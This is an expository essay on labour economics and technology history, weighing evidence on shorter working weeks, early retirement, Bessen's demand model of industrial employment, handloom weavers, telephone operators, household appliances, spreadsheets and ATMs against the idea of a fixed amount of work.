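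Hours have fallen much less than he expected. Hunt (1998) found that the average American worked as many hours a year in 1996 as in 1960. In most of the other countries she compared, annual hours fell by at least ten per cent, with the largest declines in West Germany, France and the Netherlands. Going from 40 hours a week to 15 would be a cut of more than 60 per cent.

The simplest explanation is that people kept finding things to buy and took most of the productivity gains as income. This supports the growth mindset about what people want, but it does not explain why Americans and the Dutch chose so differently, if they chose at all. In Europe, laws and union agreements shortened the week. In the United States, according to research that Walker cites, growth in the costs employers pay per worker, regardless of hours, tended to lengthen it. With these costs, two people working 20 hours each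 cost an employer more than one person working 40. Chapman's argument suggests another reason, which is that a single firm or worker has little incentive to shorten hours alone.

Campaigners are still trying to shorten working hours. ETUI (2026), the research institute of the European trade unions, reports that Spain's government proposed in 2025 to cut the working week from 40 hours to 37.5 but could not get the change through parliament.

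### What happened when countries cut the working week

If the amount of work were fixed, cutting the week from 40 hours to 39 would raise employment by about 2.6 per cent and leave total hours unchanged. West Germany provides a good test because its unions negotiated shorter hours industry by industry. Metalworking and printing were the first to cut hours, in 1985, and their standard week fell in steps from 40 hours to 37 by 1989. Some industries made no cut in those years.

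Hunt (1996), in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, compared 201 manufacturing industries. For each hour taken off the standard week, the number of hourly-paid workers rose by 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, and the total hours they worked fell by two to three per cent. Employers therefore gave some of the lost hours to additional workers but did not replace most of them. This result is hard to reconcile with a German government report that credited shorter hours with about a third of the 3.2 million jobs added between 1983 and 1992. The published version, Hunt (1999), concludes more pessimistically that the policy may have reduced employment between 1984 and 1994.

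One reason is that the unions won "full wage compensation", meaning that monthly pay did not fall with hours, so each hour cost the employer more. Another is overtime pay. Suppose an employee works 44 hours a week at $20 an hour, with a 25 per cent premium after 40 hours, and earns $900. If the premium starts after 38 hours instead, the same week costs $910. Hiring a new employee for the same 44-hour week would then cost $10 more than before, while one more hour from an existing employee would still cost $25. A firm that relies on overtime thus has a reason to lengthen its employees' hours instead of hiring.

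France cut its legal week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982. In *Employed 40 hours or not employed 39* (2002), Crépon and Kramarz compared people who had been working 40 hours or more with those already working 36 to 39. The first group was more likely to lose their jobs over the following year, and Crépon and Kramarz estimate that the one-hour cut led to the loss of between two and four per cent of jobs. But as Lopes and Tondini note, a study of people already in work misses anyone hired afterwards, so it cannot measure the net change in employment.

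The better-known French reform reduced the week from 39 hours to 35, in 2000 for firms with at least 20 workers and in 2002 for smaller ones. The government wanted to reduce unemployment by sharing out work. Keeping pay the same for four fewer hours raised the hourly wage by 11.4 per cent, and payroll tax cuts offset part of the cost. In *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*, Carry, Montialoux and colleagues used the two dates to compare firms that had made the change with firms that had not yet done so. Total hours per firm fell by about six per cent and the number of employees did not change. Without the tax cuts, employment might have fallen. Lopes and Tondini describe an earlier study in which Crépon and colleagues found more jobs in the firms that changed first, but attributed the whole gain to cheaper labour.

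Portugal's reform is easier to interpret because it came with no subsidy. In 1996 a new government cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40, giving firms about a year to adjust. Lopes and Tondini compared the firms affected with firms whose workers already had shorter hours under collective agreements. In the affected firms, monthly pay stayed the same and employment fell by less than one per cent over the next four years, too little to distinguish from zero. Firms kept up their sales, partly by charging higher prices. If the amount of work had been fixed, employment would have risen by ten per cent.

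Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, studied working-time reforms in Portugal, Italy, France, Belgium and Slovenia together, using data on 32 industries in 23 countries from 1995 to 2007. Hours fell in the industries with the most affected workers, but employment did not rise.

Almost all of these reforms raised hourly pay, so their results reflect both shorter hours and more expensive labour. Campaigners could reply that if workers accepted lower weekly pay, employers would have money to hire others. In the only such case Lopes and Tondini describe, Quebec cut the working week from 44 hours to 40 and monthly wages fell, but employment did not increase. Denmark's eight-hour day may be an exception. Hansen and Gunnesmo, in *The reduction of working hours in Denmark increased employment*, found that its introduction raised employment and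 lowered income.

France also tried the reverse, with a 2014 reform that set a minimum working week of 24 hours and affected 15 per cent of jobs. Carry (2026) estimates in *Effects of the Legal Minimum Working Time* that the reform reduced employment by 1.4 per cent and total hours by 0.5 per cent, as firms replaced women working part-time with men working longer. Longer hours for some people left fewer jobs for others, as believers in a fixed lump of labour would predict, but the total amount of work also fell.

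### Early retirement and jobs for the young

Mauroy's appeal in Lille implied that each retirement would free a job for a younger person. For the study edited by Gruber and Wise, researchers in twelve countries compared the employment of people aged 55 to 64 with that of people aged 20 to 24. Where they could, they used reforms that were not a response to youth unemployment. If a government had encouraged retirement because young people were already losing jobs, the reform would look worse than it was.

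In 1972 West Germany introduced early retirement on an unreduced pension, from age 60 for women and 63 for men. Over the next four years the employment rate of older people fell by about seven percentage points. Youth employment fell by two points and youth unemployment rose by 1.7, although a fixed amount of work would have left more jobs for the young. A Danish scheme introduced in 1979 had an even larger effect on retirement. Between 1978 and 1983, employment among men aged 61 to 65 fell by almost 23 points, while youth employment fell and youth unemployment rose by about four points each.

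Older people's employment later recovered in all twelve countries, by an average of 8.1 points after adjusting for economic conditions. Youth employment rose by 4.7 points over the same periods. Gruber and colleagues pooled the data for all years and controlled for income per head, economic growth and the size of manufacturing. A one-point rise in older people's employment was associated with a rise of 0.54 to 0.91 points in youth employment.

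This is strong evidence against a one-for-one exchange of jobs between generations, but weaker evidence that older workers create jobs for younger ones. The German and Danish comparisons both span oil shocks and the recessions that followed, when people of all ages lost their jobs, and a statistical adjustment for growth may not remove the whole effect. Gruber and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism, though they mention that fewer pensioners could mean lower taxes on earnings. National averages can also hide what happens in a single workplace. An employer with a fixed salary budget may put off hiring a trainee when a 62-year-old decides to stay, even if employers elsewhere are hiring more.

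## Weaving, steel, farming and telephone exchanges: where employment rose and where it fell (1800–1980)

The amount of work in an economy can grow while a particular industry loses jobs. Long-run records of American cotton mills, steelworks and car plants show that employment in each industry rose for decades and then fell. Machines saved labour almost continuously throughout.

Bessen assembled data on output, hours and jobs, starting in the early nineteenth century for cotton, 1860 for steel and 1910 for cars. Over the long run, output per hour grew by 2.9 per cent a year in cotton, 2.4 per cent in steel and 1.4 per cent in cars. At those rates, the labour needed to make a yard of cloth halves about every 24 years, a ton of steel about every 29 years and a car about every 50 years.

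Savings on this scale were common in American industry. In *'Mechanization Takes Command'* (2020), Atack, Margo and Rhode analysed a government study from 1899 and found that moving from hand to machine methods cut the time needed for a task by 85 per cent. But in *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), Bessen attributed much of the labour saving in nineteenth-century weaving to the knowledge and skill that weavers acquired.

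Output per hour in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth took more than three times as many hours as before. Jobs in the mills grew faster still, from 12,000 in 1820 to 122,000 in 1860, according to Macmillan's *Textile Production in the United States*. Part of this growth came from taking business from other producers. Some jobs replaced weaving that families had done at home, and some depended on a tariff that averaged 54 per cent in 1827 and held back British cloth.

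Employment in textiles and steel fell in the second half of the twentieth century. Cotton and synthetic cloth employed about 350,000 production workers in 1950, 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from 550,000 in 1950 to 100,000 in 2011. Bessen points out that output per hour in both industries grew at similar rates while employment was rising and while it was falling, so the speed of automation cannot explain the decline.

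### Why the same saving first added jobs and then removed them

Bessen's explanation is that people ran out of new uses for the product. In the early nineteenth century the average American adult owned one set of clothes, and when cloth became cheaper people bought much more of it. By the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets and also used textiles for draperies and upholstery, so further price cuts increased sales only slightly.

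The model turns this into a formula. Let F(p) be the share of all possible uses that are worth less than the price p, and let f(p) measure how many uses are worth almost exactly p. People buy for the remaining share, 1 − F(p), and the price elasticity of demand is

elasticity = p × f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p)).

A small price cut adds the uses counted by f(p). The same additions are large compared with what people already buy when they can afford only a few uses, but very small when they can afford nearly all of them.

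The formula is simple for the firm with fifty possible projects, because the values of its projects are spread evenly up to $125,000. The elasticity is p ÷ (125,000 − p), where p is the cost of a project. It is four when a project costs $100,000, one at $62,500 and about 0.67 at $50,000. As the cost falls, total hours rise to a peak of 15,625 at $62,500, then fall with every further saving.

For the three industries, Bessen assumed that the values of different uses follow a lognormal distribution, with most worth a modest amount and a few worth a great deal. He fitted the model to consumption per head, with output per hour as the main explanatory variable. The table gives his rough estimates of the elasticity at the start and end of the record. Its last column applies the simple rule that hours change by (elasticity − 1) per cent for each one per cent rise in productivity.

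| Industry | Year | Elasticity | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1810 | 2.13 | +1.13% |
| Cotton | 1995 | 0.02 | −0.98% |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +2.49% |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −0.84% |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +5.77% |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −0.85% |

Rising incomes also helped people buy more, but prices changed much more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton rose more than eight hundredfold and the price of cloth fell by a similar factor.

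The model's predictions closely match the rise and fall of employment, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. To check a simpler version, Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year and got very similar predictions for cotton and steel. Bessen took this as reassurance that the predictions were sound, but it also means that the effect of cheaper production is hard to separate in the records from that of anything else that grew steadily, such as railways or cities. All three industries also became very large, so they may not be typical of industries that automate.

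Computers offer a more independent test. If demand for manufactured goods is closer to saturation than demand for services, computers should be worse for manufacturing jobs than for service jobs. Bessen found that between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about three per cent a year in manufacturing and gains of about one per cent a year elsewhere. After adjusting for lasting differences between industries, both associations were negative, but significantly more so in manufacturing.

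Foreign competition also reduced employment. Productivity growth without matching growth in demand accounts for 71 per cent of the jobs lost in textiles between 1950 and 2011, and 80 per cent of those lost in steel. It accounts for only 35 per cent of textile job losses after 1995. Most of the later losses came from the collapse of American clothing manufacturers, which had bought much of the cloth.

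### The handloom weavers

An industry can employ more people while one of its trades disappears. In British cotton, hand weaving boomed after machines made yarn cheap, then disappeared. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures for 1788 to 1820.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory workers | Weavers' weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | not available |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240 pence |
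| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 99 pence |

Employment in handloom weaving was strong in 1820, but weavers' earnings bought much less food than they had two decades earlier. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's average weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 but only 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

The power loom cannot have caused all of the early fall in hand weavers' piece rates. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and even allowing for longer factory hours, they could have done no more than about a tenth of the hand weavers' work. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers kept arriving even as piece rates fell. The power loom did far more damage later. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them, and a boy minding two could produce up to fifteen times as much as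 a weaver at home.

Hand weavers' earlier prosperity had helped to bring in the power loom. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculated the return on building a power-loom factory between 1800 and 1814. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, counting stoppages, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could still cover its costs because factories ran for longer hours and hired women at lower pay, and because a new machine for preparing the yarn let one worker tend two looms. It also had the advantage of competing with hand weavers who earned two or three times a labourer's wage.

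Automating spinning created well-paid jobs in weaving, and the high pay encouraged inventors to automate weaving too. Allen estimates that if weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been about a tenth cheaper and a power loom would have needed a speed of about 64 to be worth installing. Looms did not reach that speed until 1822, after years of improvements made while slower looms were already in commercial use. Linen weaving in Ulster supports the argument. Manufacturers there could have adapted the same looms, but they kept weaving by hand until wages rose after the famine of the 1840s.

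Few weavers moved into the factories at first. Some valued their independence, but Acemoglu and Johnson stress that there was little other work in Lancashire before factories began to expand quickly in the 1820s. Employers also preferred women and children for the new looms. As late as 1840 an official investigator named Hickson, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, was surprised to hear that cotton handlooms were almost as numerous as ever.

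The statistician George Wood estimated a faster decline, to about 43,000 handloom weavers by 1850, when cotton factories employed about 331,000 people. The industry's total workforce had grown slightly since 1820, from about 366,000 to about 374,000. New factory jobs had roughly replaced the jobs lost at home, but they often went to different people.

### Farming

Farming's share of American employment was already falling in the nineteenth century while cotton and steel were adding jobs, even though farms were not mechanising faster. Bessen cites estimates that output per hour in corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year between the middle and the end of the century, compared with 3 per cent in cotton and steel.

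The difference came from how much more people bought when prices fell. People with only one set of clothes could use many more, while families that already had enough bread bought little extra. As households became richer, they spent a smaller share of their income on food, a pattern the statistician Ernst Engel described in 1857. Population growth and exports still kept the number of farm workers rising until about 1910.

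Farming employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900, about 22 per cent in 1930, four per cent in 1970 and two per cent in 2000. People moved into factories until the middle of the century, and increasingly into offices, shops, schools, hospitals and government. The decline in farm jobs did not leave the country as a whole short of work, though the move took most of a century.

The pace at which farm employment fell mattered to farm workers. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 13.6 million people working on farms in 1910, 9.9 million in 1950 and 4.5 million in 1970. If a farming career lasts forty years, about 2.5 per cent of farm workers retire each year. Between 1910 and 1950 the workforce shrank by only 0.8 per cent a year, so most of the decline could have come from farmers' children choosing other work. Between 1950 and 1970 it shrank by almost four per cent a year, so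 many people must have left in the middle of their working lives.

Cotton picking was one of the farm jobs lost to machines. *From the archives*, an article on the history of cotton harvesting, reports that mechanical harvesters were available in the 1920s but caught on only after the Second World War. It quotes a retired Texas farmer who says a modern machine can harvest as much on a good day as 1,000 people pulling cotton by hand. Many of the families who left cotton farms were Black sharecroppers, who farmed someone else's land for part of the crop. They often moved to northern cities, where discrimination kept them out of many of the better jobs.

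### Telephone exchanges

National statistics cannot show whether the people who lost jobs found new ones. The mechanisation of American telephone exchanges provides better evidence, because it happened at different times in different cities and the census recorded individual workers.

Until the late 1910s, operators connected nearly all calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about four per cent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, hired no Black operators until after 1940. Dial telephones and mechanical switches let callers connect local calls themselves. Each exchange needed two or three years of preparation for the changeover, which then took minutes.

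Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date each city's switch from operators to dial. They focused on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, which made it easier to compare them before and after with similar cities that still used operators.

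Feigenbaum and Gross followed operators from one census to the next, using family trees that genealogists had compiled online to find women who had changed their names when they married. They traced about 16,000 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,000 from 1930 to 1940. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances who had lived in the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not converted.

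Operators whose exchanges had converted to automatic switching were less likely to still be operators ten years later, as expected, and also less likely to be working at all. Those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while others, especially older women, tended to stop working. Many operators would have left anyway, since annual turnover was as high as 40 per cent, but those who had hoped to stay lost one of the few careers open to women.

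Younger women did much better. After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, but the share of young women in work did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid jobs such as serving food. The limited wage data available show no sign that pay fell as more of them took other jobs.

Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers developed new uses for the young women who were now available. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Depression, where employers had fewer such uses. Bessen's mechanism of falling prices and rising sales cannot explain the recovery, because Feigenbaum and Gross found that mechanical switching had little effect on productivity.

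Timing also helped the young women. Office work was expanding across the country, and the share of working women outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20 per cent in 1900 to nearly 50 per cent in 1950. The lost jobs were about two per cent of young women's employment in these cities, few enough for a growing occupation to absorb. AT&T also moved to dial gradually across the country. It had 32 per cent of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and finished in 1978. Operators had once made up more than half of the company's workforce, according to Feigenbaum and Gross in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021).

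### The automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s

After the Second World War, computers and self-regulating machinery led many Americans to expect mass unemployment. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 that automatic machines would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". Unemployment was low for most of the 1950s, but it rose in the recession of 1958 and stayed above five per cent for the next six years. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep full employment while automation replaced workers.

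In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the group's term for combining computers with automated machines. The group predicted that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour. It also predicted that many people would be unable to afford what the machines produced, since most could buy goods only with their earnings from work. It proposed that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, and spend heavily on education, housing and public transport during the transition.

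The group thought output could grow without limit, so its argument did not assume a fixed amount of work. But it expected hardly any of that growth to need people, so society would produce more and employ fewer people.

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress later that year. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. They reported in February 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". They argued that machines influenced which workers lost their jobs, but that total spending in the economy mostly determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. Unemployment would rise if output grew more slowly than productivity and the labour force combined.

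The commissioners did find that growth in output per hour had risen, from about two per cent a year in the decades before the end of the war to 3.2 per cent a year since. But without farming, the later figure was only 2.5 per cent. Much of the acceleration that people blamed on computers and automated factories had come from farms.

Employment figures soon supported the commission's view. A large tax cut in 1964 and then spending on the Vietnam War raised demand, and unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.8 per cent in 1966 and 3.5 per cent in 1969. Employers would not have hired so many people so quickly if machines had made them unnecessary. Between 1964 and 1980 the number of Americans in work rose from about 69 million to 99 million. The share of adults in work also rose, largely because more women took jobs.

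Unemployment rose again, reaching 8.5 per cent in 1975, but in a deep recession that followed a sharp rise in oil prices. Productivity growth had slowed by then, whereas the memorandum had predicted it would speed up. The commission had not foreseen the slowdown either, and its forecast covered only the next decade, so it left open what more capable machines might do later.

The commissioners disagreed with the memorandum about the future of work, but they too wanted more support for people who lost their jobs. They recommended public jobs for those who could not find other work, two years of free education after high school and a minimum income for families. President Richard Nixon proposed a version of the minimum income in 1969. The House of Representatives passed it the following year, but the Senate did not.

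## Household appliances, spreadsheets and cash machines: when tools changed how much was attempted (1920–2020)

Because nobody employs a housewife or can lay her off, housework can show what people did with the hours that a machine saved, which employment figures cannot. If a washing machine saves her two hours, she can rest, take a paid job or do more housework. Between 1920 and 1960 most American homes acquired labour-saving appliances, including washing machines and vacuum cleaners.

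In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported, in Scientific American's *Time Spent in Housework*, that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as their counterparts had 50 years earlier. Her evidence came from diaries. From the 1920s, government researchers asked thousands of women, many of them on farms, to record what they did around the clock for a week. Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a national survey from 1965, as Ramey (2008) recounts in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*. Several of the original researchers had already noticed that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as women without them.

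### Where the saved hours went at home

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's explanation in *More Work for Mother* (1983), which Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* gives in shorter form, was that standards rose. Families that had beaten their rugs twice a year began to vacuum them every week, and they changed two sheets a week instead of one. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing. Laundry took the average housewife 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. By the 1980s she was washing about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had.

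Appliances also brought work back into the home. Many households, including some poor ones, had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry but stopped once they owned a washing machine. Cars had a similar effect. Once housewives could drive, grocers stopped delivering and doctors stopped visiting patients at home. By 1974 women spent about one working day a week on the road and in shops, up from less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

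Paid workers therefore lost jobs while families attempted more, though appliances were not the only reason for the job losses. The number of household servants fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, before most homes had a vacuum cleaner, and immigration restrictions then reduced the supply further. Some families must have bought appliances because they could no longer find a maid.

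Vanek's critics objected that the women who kept diaries were not typical. Ramey answered by using one of the 1920s studies to estimate how housework varied with a woman's education and the number and ages of her children. She then applied the results to national census figures. By this estimate, married women without paid jobs did 58 hours of housework a week in 1900 and 52.5 in 1960, a decline that reflects smaller families and more schooling. The method assumes that appliances made no difference. Its 1960 estimate is very close to what women recorded in the 1965 survey, which supports that assumption.

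Some economists had believed that housework fell sharply. Stanley Lebergott estimated that it fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced much of this estimated drop to a misread table in a 1917 dissertation. Lebergott had used the 102 hours a week that everyone in the household, including servants, spent on housework, rather than the 56 hours that housewives spent.

Cowan and Ramey agree with Vanek that appliances did little to shorten the housewife's week before the mid-1960s, but they disagree about the years that followed. *Less Work For Mother?* reports that housewives were still working 50 to 60 hours a week around 1980. Ramey finds that their weekly hours fell by eight between 1965 and 1975 and then hardly changed. With adjustments for family size and education, laundry and clothing care accounted for three of those hours, and cooking and clearing up for two.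 Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than washing machines had, or whether the contraceptive pill and the women's movement were responsible. If both accounts of laundry are roughly right, rising standards absorbed the saved time for about forty years, and then women washed more in fewer hours.

Ramey also counted the housework that everyone else did. Between 1900 and 2005, women aged 18 to 64 cut their housework from 47 hours a week to 29, while men of the same age added 13 hours a week. Averaged over the whole population, including children, housework rose slightly, from 16.4 hours a week to 18.5. The average did not fall partly because households became much smaller, and cooking for four does not take twice as long as cooking for two.

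Ramey does not see this as a paradox. In a simple economic model, cheaper appliances move people from housework into paid work only if a machine can easily replace a person's time. If someone still has to sort, hang and iron every load, cheaper machines can even shift time towards the home. The historian Joel Mokyr adds that families wanted more done partly because they learned in the same decades that dirt spread disease and that a good diet protected health. Some of the extra washing and cooking may therefore have prevented illness, although Ramey leaves it to others to measure how much more households produced.

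### Spreadsheets

Unlike housewives, accountants had employers or clients to decide how they should use the time they saved. The electronic spreadsheet also saved accountants far more time than a washing machine saved anyone.

In a paper spreadsheet, each row might be an expense and each column a month. If the rent changes in March, someone has to recalculate the totals for March and the year, the profit, and any other figure that depends on them. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston, told Goldstein (2015), in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, that one small change could take a day of erasing and adding up again. In an electronic spreadsheet, a cell can hold a formula, such as income minus rent, instead of a number. When the rent changes, the program takes seconds to recalculate every cell that depends on it. VisiCalc, which brought this to personal computers, went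 on sale on 17 October 1979, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*.

Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati, was an early spreadsheet user with 40 to 50 clients, most of them small businesses. He told the journalist Steven Levy that a 20-hour job now took 15 minutes (Levy (1984), in *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*). At that rate, Jackson would need to do 80 times as many calculations to fill the same working week.

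Much of what people did with spreadsheets was new work. Firms that had updated their figures every quarter began to do so every month, week or even day. They checked their stock daily, and tracked unpaid bills and the performance of individual truck drivers. Above all, they asked what would happen if an assumption changed. Jackson's clients could see the effect of an interest rate of 18 per cent instead of 15. Sneider built a model for a client who was thinking of paying $12 million for a factory that made artificial turf. The client could vary the factory's wages, stock, mortgage rate and number of production lines. An aide to the House Armed Services Committee, who used to have barely enough time to add up the totals, could now calculate the effect of ordering fewer tanks.

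Bob Frankston, who wrote VisiCalc with its inventor Dan Bricklin, told Levy that people used to guess and now felt obliged to "run the numbers". Levy sought out enthusiasts, so his interviews cannot show how much analysis the average firm added. But he expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in 1984, so the habit was spreading fast.

The usual evidence about jobs compares accounting clerks with accountants. The BBC article repeats a calculation by the radio programme Planet Money that the United States had lost 400,000 accounting clerks since 1980 and gained 600,000 accountants. The other figures in this table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' pages *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* and *Accountants and Auditors*.

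| Occupation | Change from 1980 to the 2010s | Jobs in 2024 | Median pay in 2024 | Forecast change, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | −400,000 | 1,613,400 | $49,210 | −6% |
| Accountants and auditors | +600,000 | 1,579,800 | $81,680 | +5% |

Changes in the number of financial analysts are harder to trace because the 1980 census grouped them with other financial officers. A table of recent figures copied into *Spreadsheets and AI*, an internet message board discussion, lists 422,000 financial and investment analysts. The occupation probably grew, since Levy and Goldstein both describe how heavily takeover specialists and Wall Street firms came to rely on spreadsheets, but there is no comparable 1980 figure from which to calculate the increase.

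These counts disprove the idea that automating an occupation's most time-consuming task must destroy the occupation, but they are much weaker evidence that spreadsheets created the new jobs. As Evans points out in *Predicting AI job exposure*, companies automated accounting for a century, with calculating machines, punch cards, mainframes and databases, and the number of accountants kept rising. That number might have kept rising without VisiCalc. If there were about a million accountants in 1980, adding 600,000 was a 60 per cent increase, but total American employment also grew by about half between 1980 and 2015. Changes in tax law and financial regulation also gave accountants more to do.

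The counts also do not show that clerks became accountants. Accountants typically need a bachelor's degree and clerks do not, so many of the new jobs probably went to different people, as they had in weaving.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

The cash machine is a better case for studying how expansion can protect jobs, because Bessen identified what banks expanded. The machines took over two of a bank teller's most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. American banks installed the first ones in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), Bessen reports that the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 per cent more of them in urban areas.

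For a city that began with 100 branches, those figures imply the following.

| | 1988 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 100 | 143 |
| Tellers per branch | 20 | 13 |
| Total tellers | 2,000 | 1,859 |

The new branches replaced most but not all of the lost jobs. The city would have needed 154 branches to keep 2,000 tellers. Nationally, however, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). Total American employment grew by about a quarter over the same years, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

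Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them other services. Bessen argues that this made each teller more valuable to a bank trying to win customers from its competitors.

Changes in the law make it difficult to say how much of the expansion the machines caused. For much of the twentieth century, many states limited how many branches a bank could open, and banks could rarely open branches in other states. The states gradually relaxed their rules, and in 1994 Congress opened the way to branches across state lines. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes Bessen attributing the new branches partly to deregulation and partly to ordinary marketing. Cheaper branches would have mattered less where banks were not allowed to open them, and deregulation would probably have produced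 some new branches without any cash machines. National totals cannot separate the two effects, but a comparison between states would do better because states changed their rules in different years.

Even the fall in tellers per branch may have had more than one cause. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2001) lists telephone banking centres and small supermarket branches, along with ATMs, among the ways banks were providing services with less labour. A supermarket branch needs fewer tellers than a traditional banking hall, with or without a cash machine.

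The number of bank tellers reached about 600,000 in 2010, roughly twice the 1970 figure (University of Michigan, *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*), but had fallen to about 350,000 by 2023. Oks (2026) attributes the decline to mobile banking in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Cash machines did some of a teller's tasks, but customers still needed the branch for the others. Phones let them pay in cheques and transfer money from home. Once enough customers did so, the bank could close the branch and cut all its tellers' jobs.

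The timing fits, since the iPhone appeared in 2007 and teller numbers began to fall a few years later. But the financial crisis of 2008 came between the two. Banks merged and cut costs, and years of very low interest rates made the deposits that branches collect less valuable. Banks kept closing branches after rates rose in 2022, which favours Oks's explanation over low interest rates.

Teller jobs did not decline until about four decades after the first cash machines, though this was only about 15 years after banks began installing them quickly. They declined because bank customers found a substitute for the branch, whereas cotton jobs declined in Bessen's model because buyers ran out of new uses for a cheaper product. Someone could have correctly estimated in 2005 how many more branches people would use if branches became cheaper, and still failed to predict what happened to tellers.

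### Work that fills the time

Extra work is not always worth doing. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson opened a satirical essay in *The Economist* in November 1955 with the claim that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". He imagined an elderly woman with nothing else to do, who takes a whole day to send a postcard that a busy man would send in three minutes. She has to find the card, look for her glasses, write the message and decide whether to carry an umbrella to the postbox.

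Parkinson argued that the same thing happens in a government office through hiring. An official who feels overworked asks for two assistants rather than a colleague of equal rank, who might become a rival. Each assistant later asks for two more. Seven people now do what one did before, and all are busy because they draft, pass round and correct one another's papers.

Parkinson's best-known evidence came from the British Admiralty, which ran the navy. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships in service fell from 62 to 20, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. The comparison is amusing, but it is weak evidence because submarines and aircraft had made the navy more complicated and the First World War had left a great deal of administrative work.

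The idea is still a serious rival to the growth mindset, because both predict that people will stay busy and produce more after a tool saves them time. Betty Friedan applied it to housework in *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), and some evidence supports her. According to *Less Work For Mother?*, women with full-time jobs did about 35 hours of housework a week, compared with 50 to 60 for housewives. Ramey cites two small studies of employed married women that found even less, 25 hours in 1935 and 29 in 1952. These women may have had fewer children or more help, but it seems families could leave some of the work undone when time was short.

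Levy found similar behaviour among spreadsheet users. One accountant finished a rush job in an hour or two, left it on the desk for two days, then sent it by courier and was praised for working overtime. An insurance executive admitted to improving spreadsheet models well past the point where the effort was worthwhile, and called the habit "almost an obsession".

### Work that cancels out

Competition can also use up the time a tool saves. Dick York, a property investor in California, used a spreadsheet while negotiating a lease under which the landlord would receive rent and a share of the profits. He discovered that beyond a certain point, agreeing to a higher rent would reduce the total he paid. The landlord, who had no spreadsheet, did not notice. York's gain came entirely from the landlord. If the landlord had bought a spreadsheet too, both would have spent time on calculations and might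 have agreed on the same terms as they would have without spreadsheets.

Mitch Kapor, whose company made the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, told Levy about an investment firm that assumed people manipulated the spreadsheets they showed it. The firm kept its own model to correct for this, which was sensible but necessary only because of the extra analysis other people were doing.

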